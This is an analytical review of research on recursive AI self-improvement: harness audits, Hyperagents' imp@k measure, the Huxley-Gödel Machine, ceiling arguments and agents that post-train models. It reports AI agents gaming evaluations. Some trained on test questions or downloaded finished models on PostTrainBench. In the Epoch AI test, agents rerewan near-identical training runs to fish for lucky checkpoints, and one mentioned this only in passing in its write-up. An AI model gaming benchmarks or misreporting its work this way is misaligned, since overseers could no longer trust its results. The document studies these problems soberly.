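An audit can estimate how much of an agent's score comes from shortcuts, such as fixed answers or rules that match particular phrases. In Ding and colleagues' procedure, an AI agent searches the harness for shortcuts and disables each one with the smallest possible change, and a person checks the result. The drop in score gives a minimum estimate, because the audit can miss shortcuts that are subtle or mixed in with useful code. Deciding what counts as a shortcut takes judgment. One ALFWorld harness listed where 47 household objects are usually found, which is a shortcut in a test of planning but might be useful knowledge for a household robot.

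### Why transfer does not show compounding

A gain that survives these checks is real and reusable, but a bounded search can also find one. The web tools that GPT-5.6 Sol added should help with new search tasks and with other models, but adding them is little evidence of how easily it would find the next improvement.

Two loops can each gain ten points on fresh tasks over four rounds, one by gaining all ten in the first round and the other by gaining one, two, three and then four. A held-out test of the final agents would give the same result for both, but only the second record gives any reason to suspect compounding.

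Testing whether gains transfer to fresh tasks is still informative, mainly when the gains fail to transfer. Suppose gains would transfer with probability 0.9 if the loop compounds and 0.5 if it is a bounded search. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the loop compounds should move to 64% if the gains transfer and to 17% if they don't. These numbers are illustrative, but failure is more informative than success whenever compounding makes transfer very likely and bounded search leaves it uncertain.

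Wen and colleagues set separate criteria for gains on tasks, for keeping existing abilities and for better ways of producing updates. Held-out tests of a finished agent cover only the first two, so good results on new benchmarks by agents from the Huxley-Gödel Machine don't show that the system got better at producing updates. *Hyperagents* comes closer to testing for compounding because it moves the improver to a new kind of task and measures what the improver can produce there.

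## Whether the system gets better at improving itself

A loop can raise its agent's task scores for a long time even if its improver never changes. Gains compound only if the improver itself gets better, so that later rounds find larger improvements or find them with less work. The most direct test is therefore to compare what improvers from early and late in a run can produce.

Benchmark scores could replace this test if agents that got better at tasks always got better at improving agents too. Zhang and colleagues assumed this for the DGM, because editing a coding agent is a coding task. The assumption is much less plausible for an agent that reviews research papers, since getting better at judging research need not make it better at rewriting software.

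### Measuring an improver with imp@k

In *Hyperagents*, released in March 2026 and revised in November, some of the same researchers introduced a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k.

1. The researchers choose an improver, a starting task solver and a kind of task.
2. The improver edits the task solver to make a new version. It can see how earlier versions did on training tasks.
3. It continues, working from the starting solver or its descendants, until there are k new versions.
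4. The researchers pick the version with the best score on validation tasks.
5. They test that version and the starting solver on a third set of tasks. The difference between the two scores is imp@k.

For example, if the starting solver solves 40% of the test tasks and the best of 50 new versions solves 52%, imp@50 is 0.12.

The improver stays the same throughout the measurement. If it could edit itself, a poor improver might become a good one by the 20th version, and the result would reflect a series of improvers instead of the one under test.

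Because the validation and test tasks are separate, luck in choosing the winner does not inflate the result. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in imp@k. It treats a rise from 0.0 to 0.1 as equal to a rise from 0.7 to 0.8, which is usually harder. And k counts new versions, not computation, so an improver can gain an advantage by making more model calls per version.

### The Hyperagents experiments

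A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task solver and an improver and can edit both. The system in *Hyperagents*, called DGM-H, keeps the DGM's archive of earlier versions but drops the hand-written step in which a separate model decides what to fix. DGM-H still cannot change the model's weights, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing parents.

The first hyperagent was simple. Its task solver made one model call and returned the response. Its improver had two tools, access to the results of earlier versions, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

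Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of task:

- Coding, with the Polyglot benchmark.
- Paper review, where the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper.
- Robotics, where the agent writes a reward function, which is the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns. The training task was to walk forward, and the test task was to raise the robot's body as high as possible.
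- Mathematics grading, where the agent gives one of four grades to a solution to an olympiad problem.

The reported results are medians of five runs per method. On the full Polyglot benchmark, DGM-H improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original DGM's. The table shows test scores on paper review and robotics after 100 iterations.

| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| First version, before any editing | 0.0 | 0.060 |
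| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM-H with an improver that never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions that people adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

DGM-H did significantly better than the version with a fixed improver on both kinds of task, though on robotics the fixed improver achieved about half of the full gain. DGM-H's lead over the human-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, so self-editing roughly matched some human engineering of the improver.

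The next experiment tested whether the improver had become better in general. From each of the five runs on paper review and robotics, the researchers took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it most within a few steps. They froze its improver and applied it to mathematics grading, which the earlier runs had not used. They also transferred the improver and the task solver separately, by removing the edits to one or the other. The table lists the results of the five runs from lowest to highest.

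| Transferred from the earlier run | imp@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task solver only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

All five runs that transferred only the improver did far better than all five that transferred nothing. If the evolved and original improvers were equally good, a complete separation in this direction would happen by chance only once in 252 times. Transferring only the task solver helped much less in most runs, although one reached 0.56. These results are strong evidence that the improver had become better and that the gain carried over to tasks other than those that produced it.

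Improvers from the adapted DGM scored 0.0 in the same test, even though that system had done well on paper review and robotics. By this measure, a loop can therefore raise its task scores a lot without producing a better improver.

The evolved improvers had written tools to track scores and store notes between iterations. In one run, an edit made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. The improver recorded that the edit had overcorrected, then rewrote the prompt to include explicit grounds for rejection.

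### What the starting score of 0.0 means

The rise from 0.0 to 0.630 makes the evolved improvers look better than they are. The first task solver scored 0.0 because it did not produce its answers in the required format, not because the model could not grade mathematics. Picking one of the four grades at random, in the right format, would score about 0.25. ProofAutoGrader, a grading prompt written by people, scored 0.670 with a single model call per solution. Fixing the format and writing a good prompt could therefore account for the whole gain.

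The original improver's score of 0.0 mostly means that it failed to make this repair in 50 attempts. The evolved improvers made it reliably, which is useful, but an improver can learn to check the output format only once. The paper-review scores have the same problem, because the task has two possible answers and guessing in the right format would score 0.5. Only about 0.2 of the final 0.710 is above chance.

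If the evolved improvers were compounding, their lead should grow in a longer run. Zhang and colleagues ran DGM-H on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, this time letting the improver keep editing itself. It reached 0.640 starting from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 starting from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The frozen improvers had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations, so the longer run and self-editing added almost nothing.

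This looks like a head start that the other runs eventually made up. But both starts may have ended near the highest score this model can reach, in which case the test could show little else. When the system started from ProofAutoGrader and a transferred improver, 200 iterations raised the test score only from 0.670 to 0.700.

Letting the loop edit more of itself did not clearly help either. In one experiment, DGM-H could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which began as a random choice. In every run it arrived at a standard formula that weighs an agent's score against how rarely it has been tried. DGM-H averaged 0.491 on paper review and robotics with its own rules, compared with 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the hand-written rule, and none of these differences was significant.

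Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They report that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the cause.

The result is still evidence for compounding, but weaker evidence than a win over a stronger first improver would be. The earlier example assumed that a late improver would win with probability 0.8 under compounding and 0.2 under bounded search. A bounded search might easily find something better than such a weak first improver, so suppose the probability under bounded search is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6 instead of 4, and someone who was 50% confident in compounding should move to 62%, not 80%.

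### Rating an agent by its descendants

Running a separate contest for every improver takes a lot of compute. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates an agent's ability to improve from records the loop already keeps. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, a system that knew this quantity exactly could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

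An agent's potential to produce better descendants can't be known exactly, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it as the share of task attempts passed so far by the agent's clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 20 of 40 tasks, but its two children solve only 10 and 12 of 40. The clade's success rate is 42 out of 120, or 35%. Agent B solves only 16 of 40, but its two children solve 22 and 24, so its clade's rate is 52%. The HGM therefore favours B as a parent, even though A's own score is higher.

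To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's rating of an agent and the best score any of its descendants achieved. The comparison included SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 none.

| Rating | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own performance, as used in SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
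| The agent's own performance, as used in the DGM | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| The clade's success rate, as used in the HGM | 0.78 | 0.63 |

To avoid circularity, the HGM's rating excluded the branch with the best descendant. The correlation between an agent's own performance and its descendants' was at most 0.44, so the agent's performance accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in how well its descendants did. This is evidence against the DGM's assumption that agents that perform better also produce better descendants.

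The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because noisy scores lower a correlation even when the underlying abilities are closely related. A score on 60 tasks has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance. The HGM's rating pools the results of many agents, so it is less noisy and would predict better for that reason alone.

Clade metaproductivity also doesn't separate an agent's skill at making improvements from the quality of its code as a base for anybody's improvements, since either can lead to strong descendants. In an imp@k comparison, every improver works on the same starting solver, so the quality of the base cannot explain the result.

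The idea seems to help a little in guiding a search. After 800 task attempts, the HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The HGM used less than half the DGM's processor time, partly because it ran its edits and tests in parallel.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an evolved agent's gains transfer to new tasks and a different model. A longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 mini as the solver's model, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite that were not in the search, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. With GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, the evolved agent solved 48.8% of those 207 tasks, compared with 48.3% for SWE-agent, a human-designed harness, running on Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison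 did not include the original harness with GPT-5, so it is unclear how much the evolved harness contributed to that score. All of these tests measure how well the finished agent solves tasks, not how well it can make further improvements.

### Whether stronger models make better edits

Gains in general ability can compound only if more capable systems are better improvers. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using seven models as improvers for the same three task solvers. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (which tests the use of outside tools) and SkillsBench (which tests whether agents can follow written procedures called skills).

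The quality of the edits barely depended on the strength of the model that wrote them. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst improvers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points, and the ranking changed from one benchmark to the next. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench, with a gain of 8.2 points, and last on MCP-Atlas, with 0.6. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one task, these two models wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill raised the solver's score from 0.67 to 1.0.

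This is a serious problem for a simple version of the compounding reading, because these models differ greatly in how well they solve tasks. Without any edits, Opus 4.6 solved 74.2% of the SWE-bench tasks and Qwen3-235B solved 20.7%. If a gap of more than 50 points in coding ability gives no advantage in editing a coding agent, we should not expect much advantage from the ten points a loop adds.

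However, the experiment had little chance of revealing an advantage.

- The improvers wrote skills and, on MCP-Atlas, prompts and memories. They could not change the tools or control logic, where programming ability should matter more.
- The gains were small, so a gap of 3.1 points is large in proportion. On SkillsBench, the best improver's gain was two and a half times the worst's.
- The percentages for SkillsBench fit a set of 86 tasks. Averaged over three solvers, Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Opus 4.6 amounts to about four successes in 258 attempts, which could easily be chance.
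- Lin and colleagues scored each task with the harness as it stood at that point in the sequence. The totals therefore include early tasks, which the edits had hardly affected yet.

The results were very different when models could rewrite the whole harness. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, each model started with the same 49-line program and edited its own harness. After five rounds, the average change on held-out tasks from five benchmarks was as follows.

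| Model | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 | 1.4 to 9.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 | −2.0 to 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.0 | 1.5 to 8.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.2 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are the weaker models of their families. Luna's loss came mainly from code it added to delete older messages when a conversation grew long, which sometimes removed the user's request. Its runs then took longer because it had lost information it needed. Luna treated the extra steps as useless repetition and, over the next three rounds, cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Since Luna also used this harness to make its edits, the fault may have compounded by making its later edits worse too.

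This study can't isolate editing ability, because the same model did both the editing and the solving. It also accepted any new version that ran, without checking that it scored better, which gave bad edits more influence than they would have in most loops. Evo-Bench is more informative, because its improvers could change code while the solver's model stayed the same, and their gains ranged from 6.2 to 16.6 points. Model strength probably matters little for writing down a lesson from a failed task and more for redesigning a program, but no study has varied the scope of edits while holding everything else constant.

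### One step of improving the improver, on a robot

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) addresses the question more directly than most studies because it compares an improver with its own successor. The agent controls a simulated robot arm that rearranges objects on a table, and it may make at most 14 model requests per task. The model is frozen, and the loop can change only the text the model reads. The improver follows a written method for turning failures into new rules and facts, and an outer loop can rewrite this method.

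Ordinary self-improvement worked well. The starting harness passed 42 of 99 attempts at unfamiliar kinds of task, and five improvement runs each raised that number by between 18 and 42. Most of the gain came from the first one or two accepted edits, which made the agent do more with each request.

Improving the method was harder. In the first attempt, the outer loop rewrote it three times, and each rewrite did slightly worse than the original. The rewrites were full of operating instructions for this particular robot and contained little about how to learn from failures. Yang and Xu then added a rule that the method must apply to any robot. In the second attempt, the system accepted one of three rewrites. The accepted rewrite's harnesses passed 112 of 144 trials, compared with 83 for the original method's. But a nearly identical version of the original method had scored 117 in the first attempt,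 so part of the gain came from an unlucky baseline run.

To check, Yang and Xu ran each method three more times from the same starting harness and with the same budget. The table shows how many attempts the resulting harnesses passed on two held-out sets of 99.

| Method | First held-out set | Second held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42, 42, 82 | 33, 33, 72 |
| Rewritten | 66, 79, 84 | 58, 75, 81 |

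The rewritten method produced a better harness in every run. The original did so once and kept the starting harness in the other two runs. The rewritten method's advantage looks very unlikely to be due to chance when all attempts are pooled, but attempts with the same harness are not independent tests of the method that wrote it. Yang and Xu therefore also treated each run as one observation. If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise 15% of the time on the first set and 10% on the second.

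Three runs per method were too few to settle whether the rewritten method was better than the original. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if the methods were equally good, there would be a 5% chance of every run of the rewritten method beating every run of the original. If the rewritten method succeeds 90% of the time and the original a third of the time, it would take roughly a dozen runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

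Yang and Xu conclude that their experiment includes one step of improving the improver, but leaves unresolved whether the rewritten method is better than the original. They had decided in advance to claim a verified and safe recursive gain only if the rewritten method caused no more unsafe events than the original. The rewritten method failed this condition because one of its harnesses made the gripper touch the table twice.

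### A test across successive generations

*Hyperagents* compares an original improver with one evolved improver, and the robot study compares one method with its successor. Showing that improvement compounds would take a longer sequence of comparisons. Yang and Xu's definition of recursive self-improvement, which they take from earlier work on robots, requires every updated improver to beat its predecessor from the same start and with the same budget. The right experiment would test that requirement, and could combine it with imp@k.

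1. Begin with a competent improver and call it generation 0. Give it a fixed budget to produce generation 1, give generation 1 the same budget to produce generation 2, and so on.
2. Freeze a copy of each generation.
3. Choose new kinds of task that played no part in producing the improvers. For each, write one starting solver that already follows the required format and has a sensible prompt, but still has plenty of room to improve.
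4. Let every generation improve that same solver with the same amount of computation, and measure imp@k on held-out tasks.
5. Repeat the whole procedure from generation 0, because one lucky edit early on can affect every later generation.

If the starting solver is competent, no improver can win just by repairing the output format, a possibility that made the Hyperagents result hard to interpret. Using new kinds of task keeps an improver from carrying over ready-made answers. Recording results at several values of k would also give the slope for each generation.

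The invented figures below show why the test needs more than two generations. They give imp@50 in percentage points.

| Generation | One useful discovery | Steady progress | Accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 14 |

A study that stopped at generation 1 would find the largest improvement in the column that shows no further improvement after that. Tools for storing notes and tracking scores, like those in *Hyperagents*, could easily produce that pattern. An improver that keeps getting better would produce results like those in one of the other two columns.

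The experiment should also include a control like the one missing from the ELITE study, in this case an improver that the same model writes in a single session, without a loop. Good software engineers keep notes and track results, and a model may know this well enough to build tools for both when asked.

The number of repeats needed depends on how much the results vary. In *Hyperagents*, the five runs that transferred only the improver had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two generations would require about 13 repeats of each generation, and a 10-point difference would require about four.

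Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 iterations on paper review and robotics use about 84 million tokens. By their figures, measuring imp@50 on mathematics grading would take about 22 million. Thirteen repeats of a four-generation test, with two new kinds of task that use as many tokens as grading, would take about 5.5 billion. That is only somewhat more than the 4.2 billion that a single Self-Harness search used.

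## Whether loops can improve training procedures and model weights

*Hyperagents* and the robot study both changed the improver but kept the model's weights frozen. If those weights limit what any harness can achieve, this kind of progress must eventually stop, and only loops that also produce better models could keep compounding.

### The argument for a ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues treat a self-improving system as a model with frozen weights plus a harness that the system can rewrite.

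1. Rewriting the harness can bring new results within reach while the weights stay the same.
2. However good the harness becomes, the quality of the system's work never exceeds a maximum M that depends on the weights.
3. If every round raises quality, the gains from all rounds together can't exceed M minus the starting quality. They must therefore shrink towards zero.
4. To get past M, the system has to change its weights or its architecture.

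Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions, and the other two follow from step 2. Step 1 matters because it makes progress toward the ceiling uneven. Suppose an agent's quality starts at 40, its present tools allow at most 50, and the ceiling M is 80. Its gains will shrink as it nears 50, but that doesn't mean the loop is finished. If the agent then writes a tool that allows 70, its gains will pick up again, though no sequence of tools can take it past 80.

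This argument rests on a general result that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call the stationarity dichotomy. Gains shrink to zero if quality has a fixed ceiling, but quality rises without limit if the set of edits within reach keeps growing so that every round adds at least some fixed amount. The dichotomy omits a third case, in which gains shrink towards zero but their total still grows without limit, as with gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These gains take about 12,000 rounds to reach a total of 10, so this kind of unlimited growth would be of little practical interest.

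### Whether tools and memory could keep raising the ceiling

Step 2 holds if quality means a benchmark score, because no score exceeds 100%. But then the ceiling may have little to do with the model. One harness in Ding and colleagues' study solved every ALFWorld search task without calling its model. Weights limited that harness only when it was written, by limiting what the model writing it could produce.

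If quality is open-ended, step 2 is harder to defend. A computer's processor has fixed circuits, yet new programs and more storage keep extending what it can do. Similarly, a frozen model with an external memory can save a method, find it again later and build on it.

The comparison with a processor fails because models are less reliable. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 500-step task correctly less than 1% of the time, unless it detects and corrects its mistakes. Tools can do some of the checking, but what the model checks, which notes it relies on and what it tries next still depend on its weights.

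A harness that can run any code could train a second model and hand the hard decisions to it. The original weights would not have changed, but the system would now contain better ones. The argument about frozen models is therefore useful only if it defines the harness to exclude new models.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' own data do not establish that frozen weights cause agents' gains to level off. They gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues. The choice of model made a large difference, with Claude Haiku 4.5 solving 29% to 38% of the issues, depending on the feedback it got, and the stronger Claude Sonnet solving 71% to 75%. Repeated revision soon added little, as Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these agents could not rewrite their harness, and the issues left for later rounds were harder. In a separate analysis of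 real programming work, the amount of code changed fell from commit to commit with AI. It fell similarly in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so levelling off is not evidence that frozen weights are the cause.

The experiment they propose would test step 1 directly. One frozen model would work with four harnesses: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write tools and keep them for later rounds. For each harness, researchers would measure the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If a richer harness raises the level at which that share flattens out as attempts increase, harness edits extend the range of tasks the model can solve. To test step 2, researchers would also need to run the tool-writing agent until it stopped improving, then repeat the run with a stronger model.

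Step 2 is probably true of today's models. But the argument shows only that a ceiling exists, not how high it is, and a forecaster needs to know whether a loop would become very capable before reaching it.

### What changing the weights can mean

Reports of AI that trains AI often run together three different achievements:

- A system trains a model once, and the model's scores rise.
- A system finds a better way of training, which can also improve later models.
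- The newly trained model takes over as the improver and runs the next round.

Once a model's weights change, the ceiling set by the old weights no longer applies. But improvement compounds only if the new model takes over the work of improvement and does it better than its predecessor did.

### Models that learn from their own answers

The simplest way for a model to change its own weights is to train on answers it has produced. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines how far a model can improve this way when it gets questions but no answers. The main tests used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the rest always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. These puzzles have definite solutions and can be made at any difficulty.

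The paper compares four self-training strategies: having the model check its answers once, having it criticise and revise them over several turns, repeating the training, and moving from easy puzzles to hard ones. Self-training consistently improved on the original model but then levelled off, even with much more computation, and generally stayed clearly behind training on correct answers. The exception was Gemma 12B, a larger model, which nearly closed the gap by criticising and revising its answers. Gains on ordinary reasoning benchmarks were modest.

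This plateau looks like the result of a finite stock of improvements, as in the simple model of bounded search, even though the weights could change. The most likely reason is the quality of the training signal. Correct answers bring in outside information, whereas a model that grades its own work can only make better use of information it already has. Chen and colleagues see the same pattern across their survey, with self-improvement strongest where a formal checker evaluates the results and weakest where a model evaluates its own. AI research falls in between, because an experiment can show whether a training method works, but each check requires a training run.

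### Agents that train other models

Much of the recent work gives an agent a different, usually smaller model to train. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. An agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, one graphics processor and ten hours. The four base models and seven target benchmarks make 28 combinations. When *PostTrainBench* came out in March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained.

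Scores have since risen. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on a revised version of the benchmark and listed official results for others. The right-hand column below shows each score as a share of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions.

| Who did the post-training | Score | Share of gap closed |
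|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.1 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after RSI-Dojo training | 30.0 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (official result) | 33.8 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 66% |
| The models' developers | 51.1 | 100% |

The comparison between agents and developers is unfair to both. Developers had far more than the agents' ten hours on one processor, but they were building general assistants, while the agents trained models for one benchmark at a time. Some agents in the original study also took shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training their own. In ten runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used another shortcut by having its models learn from a larger one. The rules allow this, but Gao and colleagues regard it as a relatively simple way to raise a score.

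The two Qwen rows are the most relevant to compounding because they show a model getting better at improving other models after its own weights changed. Gao and colleagues turned research papers and existing evaluations into 281 practice tasks and recorded stronger models working on them. They then trained Qwen on 324 sessions in which the agent had worked sensibly and improved the model it was training. Qwen's score as a trainer of other models more than doubled with the same harness before and after.

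Much of that gain was in reliability. Qwen completed a valid training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations before its own training, and in all 28 afterwards. Its early gains typically came from repairs such as making a model stop when its answer was finished, which an agent needs to learn only once. In a shorter version of the benchmark, Qwen achieved nothing on AIME 2025. The stronger models had seldom succeeded at hard mathematics, so it had few good examples to learn from. Any loop that trains on its successes has this weakness, because harder tasks produce fewer successes to train on.

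### When the agent can choose only the training data

An agent on PostTrainBench can fail because its script crashes, which has little to do with its judgment about training. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the engineering. Its agents design training data and choose a few settings, and a fixed service handles the rest. Every attempt starts from the same base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the selected model solved, with one run per entry.

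| Benchmark | Base model | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 30.0 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

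Training helped in 20 of the 24 cases, sometimes a lot. But every agent could use Claude Opus 4.8 as a source of worked examples, so much of the gain may come from a weak model learning from a strong one. A leading model that trained its own successor would have no stronger model to learn from.

Meng and colleagues emphasise that agents used feedback unreliably. By one measure, revising after feedback did no better than starting afresh. In their data, a later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs, or 58%. Half the runs had no more than four or five valid attempts, and if four or five attempts were independent draws, a later one would be best 75% to 80% of the time. Meng and colleagues also report that, of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt, 18 ended on a worse one and the other five only equalled it. This is weaker evidence, because by definition no later attempt could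 have beaten the best one.

They also tried something closer to self-improvement, in which an agent running on Kimi K2.6 trained Kimi K2.6 itself. Before this training, the model solved 33% of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The agent made seven attempts, and the six it tested scored 8%, 10%, 21%, 16%, 22% and 21%. The 22% came from an attempt in which the agent trained the model for only one step on one tiny example, to check whether training itself did damage.

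A model that has barely changed should score about the same as the original. The 11-point gap could be chance, since each score has a standard error of four or five points, or the way the service ran the retrained models may have lowered all their scores. Either way, none of the agent's real attempts beat its dummy. Meng and colleagues suggest that an already well-trained model leaves much less room for easy gains than a base model, which would matter a great deal for any loop that starts from a leading model.

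### Agents that look for better training methods

A better training method can be worth more than a better model, because every later model can use it. In an early case, Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs with Gemini models, had found a faster way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. That operation ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

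So AI-written code sped up the training of the model family that wrote it, but the feedback was very weak. A 1% saving on a 100-day training run means the next model arrives one day sooner, and it would take 69 successive savings of that size to halve the training time.

Agents have since begun to work on the training recipe. Prime Intellect had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small GPT to a fixed standard. The agents started from a recipe that takes 3,290 steps, and the latest record claim was 2,600. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects, including one by Prime Intellect, in which agents beat human experts at tasks of this kind. In each project, the agent had a number to improve and could test many ideas against it.

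*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the agents had never seen. The human method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), lets a model learn from written feedback, such as error messages, and not only from a score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and a strong existing method to beat.

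By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. At similar running times, Sol achieved 15%, apparently by adapting earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing. A loop that accepted such reports would treat lucky scores as real improvements and build on them.

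The task should have been easier for newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, but still fell short of it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. The difficulty was therefore in carrying out a known idea as well as in coming up with one.

Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most ideas researchers try don't work, so the 15% doesn't measure how Sol compares with a typical researcher. A fair comparison would give several human teams the same starting point and computing time, and many of them might also achieve little. The test also covers only one method, so it can't show how often agents would fail elsewhere.

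Kirgis and colleagues also gave their agents no metric to improve. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when data no longer resemble the data a tabular model was built for. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

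The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent had dropped its most ambitious idea within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and never fundamentally changed course. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

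Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But the faults were fairly obvious, and AI reviewers found many of the ones the graders found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to do better research. These two cases can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

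How much this matters for self-improvement depends on how AI progress happens. Agents already do a good part of the work if most progress comes from raising scores on known metrics, but they are much further from running the process if it depends on choosing which questions to ask and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress comes from each.

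### Whether any study closes the loop

None of these studies has a newly trained model take over the search for better ways to train its successor.

| Study | What changed | Who ran the next round |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* | A model's own weights | In repeated training, the new model, but only to produce training material under a fixed procedure |
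| AlphaEvolve | One operation in Gemini's training | Google DeepMind did not report an experiment on this |
| *PostTrainBench* | Weights of small models | The same agent |
| Gao and colleagues | An agent's skill at training other models | Nobody, as there was no second round |
| Meng and colleagues | Weights of a base model or of Kimi K2.6 | The same agent |
| Owen and Bye | Training methods | The same agent |

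The self-training study comes closest in form to compounding self-improvement, but its gains levelled off, which shows that a closed loop does not necessarily compound. In CoEvoBench too, the agents retrained a small model but never themselves. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers weeks in post-training a smaller model, but there again the larger model was not training itself.

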